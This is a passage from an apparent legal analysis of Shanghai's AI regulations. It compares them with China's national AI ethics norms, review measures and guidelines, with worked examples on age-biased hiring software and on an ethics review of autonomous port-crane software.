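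The conditions on that list are fairly strict. Someone who used a radio frequency without permission escapes a fine only if it was a first offence and the person corrected it promptly, caused no harmful interference, made no money from it, and dismantled and destroyed the equipment. An AI list with similar conditions would weaken deterrence only slightly. For example, a department could accept that there was no harm only if the company showed that it had checked.

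### An example: software that ranks older applicants lower

Suppose a Shanghai retailer buys software that ranks job applicants by their similarity to its current staff, most of whom are under 35. The software ranks a qualified 48-year-old near the bottom, and the recruiter reads only the top 50 applications.

**Article 65.** Hiring software might well count as high-risk, but without a public list or detailed measures, neither the retailer nor the vendor can know whether it does. In practice, no review under this article blocks the software. The leniency clause probably wouldn't protect the retailer either. Age bias in hiring is not among the six items on the city labour bureau's 2025 no-penalty list. The closest item covers employers that illegally test applicants for hepatitis B, and it applies only if the test did not actually harm anyone's right to equal employment. By that standard,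 an employer whose software had kept people from getting interviews would not qualify.

The third prohibition in Article 67 mentions age, but it protects "users", and the vendor's user is arguably the retailer. A court could read "users" broadly enough to include the people the software ranks. Otherwise, the applicant would have to rely on the sixth prohibition and show that the vendor had broken some other law.

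Article 69 fits best because it expressly covers hiring. The retailer could argue that it never "set" a discriminatory condition, since the software picked up the pattern from past data. That defence is weak, particularly if the retailer knew about the pattern and kept using the ranking. But the labour bureau could not fine the retailer under Article 69 alone.

The consequences therefore have to come from national law, which gives less protection against age discrimination than against sex discrimination. The Employment Promotion Law lets people sue over discrimination in hiring, but it names only ethnicity, race, sex and religious belief, followed by "etc.", so the applicant would have to persuade a court that "etc." includes age. If the software had ranked women lower instead, the labour bureau could use the law on women's rights to order a correction and, if the retailer refused or the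 case was serious, fine it 10,000 to 50,000 yuan.

The applicant would probably do better to rely on the Personal Information Protection Law. It requires the retailer to assess the impact of automated decision-making in advance and to ensure that the results are fair. If a decision has a major effect on someone, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The retailer might argue that a recruiter made the final choice, but the recruiter never opened this application, so the software in effect rejected it. Regulators could order the retailer to correct the system and fine it up to 1 million yuan if it refused, or more in a serious case. The applicant could also claim damages, and the retailer would have to prove that it was not at fault.

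## How the provisions relate to national AI ethics documents

Article 69 requires employers to comply with "ethical norms" (伦理规范). The best-known national document with those words in its title is the Ethical Norms, published in 2021, a year before the Regulations. The two texts have a good deal in common, but the Regulations do not cite the Norms. National policy has since moved from principles to a review procedure for AI research.

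### The 2021 Ethical Norms

A national committee of experts on AI governance published the Norms on 25 September 2021. Shen and Liu describe the committee's origins in *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI*. In 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led the creation of an office in which 15 departments coordinate AI policy. The office set up the governance committee in March 2019, and MOST invited scholars of public administration, computer science, ethics and other fields to join. That June the committee released eight general principles for responsible AI, which the Norms develop in more detail.

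The Chinese text on the Ministry of Science and Technology's website, *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (2021), has 25 articles. Article 3 contains six basic principles: advance human welfare, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen accountability, and improve ethical literacy. The principle of control is the most concrete, since it says people should be able to decline an AI service and to leave an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time.

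Another 18 norms cover four kinds of activity:

- **Management** includes policymaking, regulation and supervision. Officials should monitor risks, define the limits of their own powers, and respect people's privacy, freedom and dignity.
- **Research and development** norms ask developers to avoid unethical projects, improve their data and make systems more transparent. They should also strengthen ethics review when they collect data and design algorithms, to avoid bias.
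- **Supply** norms ask companies to tell users when a product relies on AI, label its limits and offer a simple way to opt out. Companies should also prepare for failures, with plans to compensate losses.
- **Use** includes buying AI as well as operating it. Users should evaluate a product beforehand, use it in good faith, report security flaws and learn the skills they need.

CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), an English translation, notes that the Norms contain no enforcement method or punishments. Their supporters hoped that companies would see a benefit in following them. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, argued in an interview about the release that small problems can accumulate until all of society opposes a technology. In Xue's view, the Norms gave companies a clear standard and government departments a useful guide.

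### Comparison with the Regulations

| Subject | 2021 Ethical Norms | Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| People first | Article 3 | Article 4 |
| Discrimination | Developers should avoid bias in data and algorithms (Article 13) | Suppliers and employers must not discriminate (Articles 67 and 69) |
| Privacy | Informed consent; lawful and necessary use of data (Article 3) | Ban on products that infringe privacy (Article 67) |
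| Vulnerable groups | Alternatives to AI as needed (Article 3) | Alternatives where necessary in public services (Article 70) |
| Human control | Rights to refuse, leave and halt AI (Article 3) | No such rights; "controllability" is a criterion in reviews of high-risk AI (Article 65) |
| Users | Good-faith use, feedback and skills (Articles 18–22) | Some prohibitions, but no comparable duties |
| Standing ethics committee | None | Article 66 |
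| Risk tiers | None | Article 65 |
| AI in staff management | No specific rule | Article 69 |

The difference on human control matters most to ordinary people. Under the Norms, a patient should be free to refuse an AI diagnosis for any reason, but Article 70 of the Regulations requires the hospital to offer an alternative only where one is "necessary".

Article 7 of the Norms also forbids officials to infringe people's rights through the improper use of power. Shanghai's regulations devote five articles to expanding the city's use of AI in administration and the courts, but they set no similar limit on the officials who use it.

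### Shared content and legal derivation

The Regulations do not name the 2021 Ethical Norms. They cite only one national AI plan, the State Council's 2017 development plan for new-generation AI, in Article 71. According to Shen and Liu, that plan called for initial ethical norms by 2020, initial laws and regulations by 2025 and a more complete system by 2030. Article 71 refers to the plan only to define AI technologies, such as machine learning, computer vision and biometric recognition, and takes no ethical standard from it. The Norms are also linked to the 2017 plan, because the governance committee wrote them to implement it.

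According to Article 1, the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress made the Regulations in accordance with "relevant laws and administrative regulations". The Norms are neither laws nor administrative regulations. If the national committee revised or withdrew the Norms, the Regulations would stay the same.

The drafters may still have used the Norms as a model. The clause on alternatives for vulnerable groups is close to the one in Article 3 of the Norms, and both texts use the term "agile governance" (敏捷治理). However, phrases like "people first" are common in Chinese policy documents, and both sets of drafters could have taken the rules on privacy and competition from national statutes. The similar wording is therefore weak evidence of borrowing, and borrowing would not give the Norms legal force.

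Article 69 is the only provision under which the Norms might matter in a dispute. If a court read "ethical norms" to include the national document, a retailer should have evaluated its hiring software before using it, as Article 18 of the Norms advises. The retailer could reply that the legislature would have named the document if it had meant to bind employers to it. This argument is reasonable, and the Norms would probably serve at most as an aid to interpretation.

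In Chongqing, another city with the rank of a province, the Science and Technology Bureau's guide to ethics review, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), explicitly lists the 2021 Ethical Norms among its bases. It also covers the "management, research and development, supply and use" of AI, the same four categories used in the Norms. Shanghai's ethics expert committee could do the same in its guidelines, since Article 24 of the Norms invites local departments, companies, universities and other institutions to write more specific versions.

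### From principles to procedure

In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics. These apply to all of science, and later rules on AI cite them as a basis. According to Xinhua, they also called for a national academic body on ethics, which became the society founded in Shanghai in November 2026. Shanghai's Regulations, adopted six months after the Opinions, do not cite them.

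The trial review measures, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), turned this policy into a procedure. MOST and nine other bodies issued them in September 2023, and they took effect on 1 December. Institutions working in fields such as life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics review committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. Other institutions may set one up if they need it.

The measures specify what Article 66 of the Regulations leaves vague. An ethics review committee needs at least seven members, including people of different sexes and people from outside the institution. Members serve for up to five years and must withdraw from cases in which they have a conflict of interest. Decisions need the approval of two-thirds of the members present.

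Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. MOST published a list of seven types of such projects, three of them related to AI. *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (Zhou, Sun and Zhou 2024), a commentary on the measures, singles out the list and the second review as innovations. Shanghai had provided for a list of high-risk AI a year earlier, in Article 65, but its list was to cover products and services rather than research. The national list was public from the start, unlike Shanghai's.

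AI ethics then entered a national statute when the national legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) reports that a new article on AI supports basic research and infrastructure and calls for stronger ethical standards, risk monitoring and safety regulation. The new article commits the state to these aims without requiring companies to follow any particular code. It doesn't seem to conflict with Shanghai's provisions, which pursue the same mix of goals.

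### How the 2026 procedure works

The 2026 Review Measures adapt the 2023 procedure to AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other bodies adopted them on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, and published them in early April. They apply to AI research and development that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development.

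Suppose a Shanghai company wants to develop software that runs port cranes without a human operator. An accident could injure dockworkers, so the project needs a review. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which contains an English translation of the Measures, sets out the steps:

1. **Application.** The project leader applies to the company's ethics review committee. The application describes the algorithm, the sources of data, the tests and the expected users, and includes an assessment of ethical risks and an emergency plan. If the company has no committee, or its committee cannot handle the case, it hires an ethics review and service centre.
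2. **Choice of procedure.** The committee decides how to handle the case. Two members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, and an urgent review generally takes no more than 72 hours. The crane software needs the general procedure, with a meeting of at least five members who between them know AI technology, its applications, ethics and law.
3. **Examination.** The committee considers human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. For the cranes, it would ask whether an operator can intervene, how the software copes with extreme conditions and whether its logs would show what caused an accident.
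4. **Decision.** Within 30 days, the committee approves the project, approves it with changes or rejects it. It can take longer over complex cases. The company has three working days to appeal.
5. **Second review.** Because the cranes would operate with a high degree of autonomy where safety is at risk, the company must also apply to the local authority for an expert review. The authority forms a panel of at least five experts, who check whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable. The authority reports back within 30 days, and the committee makes the final decision on the basis of the panel's opinion.
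6. **Follow-up.** The committee generally checks a project that needed a second review at least every six months, and other projects at least once a year. It can suspend or stop the work if the risks change.

Two other groups of projects need a second review: human–machine integration systems that significantly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, and algorithms and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Many projects in the latter group may not need it, because the authorities can waive it where existing rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis already make ethical compliance a condition.

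Article 9 of the 2026 Measures refers back to the 2023 rule, which makes an ethics review committee compulsory only where the research touches on sensitive areas. A company without a committee still has to send a risky project to a service centre. Geopolitechs' commentary overstates the requirement when it describes a committee as compulsory for every university, research institution and company that develops AI.

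The ministries also tightened the text before adopting it. The August 2025 draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), required a committee only from institutions with the "necessary prerequisites", which might have let a poorly equipped company avoid the duty. The final version also makes privacy a separate subject of review and bars a service centre from carrying out both reviews of the same project.

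Like Shanghai's legislators, the ministries created no penalties of their own. Violations fall under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and other statutes, according to *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. But the review procedure is easier to enforce than a duty to "strengthen ethical awareness", since a regulator can fairly easily check whether a company applied for a review.

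### The May 2026 guidelines

The 2026 Measures mainly concern research and development, while new guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications deal with products in use. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the guidelines and released them on 19 May 2026, and the Cyberspace Administration posted them on its website. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* describes them as a reference document that creates no new rules.

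TC260's ethics-safety guidelines for AI applications are soft law, like the 2021 Ethical Norms, and include some of what Shanghai's regulations left out. SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026), a translation of TC260's own explanation, lists nine principles, including human control, fairness and privacy. Under the guidelines, developers should not focus only on performance metrics, service providers should guarantee a right to opt out, and users should use AI rationally and protect themselves.

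A Shanghai guideline on the same general principles would now add little. The ethics expert committee could be more useful if it wrote about particular local settings, such as hospital triage or traffic control, and explained what a right to opt out means in each.

### What remains for Shanghai's committee

The national rules give a substantial role to the department that each provincial-level government puts in charge of AI ethics review, so Shanghai's municipal government has to designate one. That department organises second reviews for most institutions in the city, although centrally owned companies and institutions directly under central bodies apply to the national ministries instead. It also supervises reviews, and can set up service centres and write detailed local rules.

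The 2026 Measures contain no role for a municipal advisory committee like the one in Article 66. The department could invite the committee's members to join expert panels or ask the committee to draft local rules. It could also ask the city's general science and technology ethics committee, formed in 2025, to draft them. A member who also sat on a company's ethics review committee could not join the expert panel for a project that the company's committee had reviewed.

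The ethics expert committee's most distinctive remaining task is probably to assess AI that is already in use. A hospital that buys finished diagnostic software may never have to apply for an ethics review, because it is not developing anything. Even if the developer's committee reviewed the software, that committee may have known little about the hospital's patients. Article 66 covers "applications" in health and public safety, so Shanghai's committee could examine such cases, but it would depend on the hospital's cooperation.

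Searches found no Shanghai rules that carry out the 2026 Measures. The only local document on ShanghaiTech University's July 2026 list is a standard for ethics review in life sciences and medicine, but the city had had only three months to act by then.

Pudong, a large district of Shanghai, has a mandate to go further under its 2023 to 2027 reform plan, which calls for exploring ethical rules for AI and biomedicine, joint review and a fast track. The Pudong government (浦东新区政府) quotes this passage in measures to speed up ethics review, but those measures cover medical research, not AI.

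A national pilot programme may produce the missing rules. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the programme was to start in provincial-level regions with a national pilot zone for AI innovation and application. Shanghai qualifies because Pudong was the first such zone, as China Central Television's news service noted in July 2026. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, the programme ran from 1 June to 30 November 2026. Provincial authorities were to refine their review rules and conduct at least three expert reviews.

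MIIT confirmed in August that several cities were taking part in the pilot, according to the Beijing News (新京报), but searches found no confirmation that Shanghai was one of them. The pilot ended only days ago, so its results may not have been published yet.

### From soft law to binding law

Shen and Liu describe China's rules on AI as developing from soft law to hard law, or binding legislation. In their account, soft law can fill gaps while a technology is changing quickly. Companies adopt it voluntarily or write it into contracts, and public opinion and competition put pressure on those that don't. Legislators hesitate to replace it because a statute may soon become outdated, but without one they may have no clear answer to new problems.

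The national documents fit this account fairly well. The 2021 Norms only asked developers to strengthen ethics review, but by 2026 ministries had prescribed who conducts it, what reviewers examine and how long they may take. Five of the six subjects of review correspond to basic principles in the Norms. The sixth, transparency, replaces the principle of ethical literacy and appears in the Norms as a standard for developers. The 2026 Measures don't cite the Norms as a basis either, so the content carried over without a formal legal link.

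Shanghai adopted a binding law before the national review procedure existed, but much of the law's ethics content is advice, encouragement and plans to explore. A text's legal form is therefore a poor guide to how much it requires. At least before a risky project begins, a trial measure from a group of ministries now requires more of a Shanghai AI developer than the ethics articles of the city's law do.

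Soft law also persists at the national level, for example in the May 2026 guidelines. This is consistent with Shen and Liu's account, which also describes a system that gives equal weight to soft and hard law. They note that technical standards can become binding indirectly when a law refers to them, as ethical norms might through Article 69.
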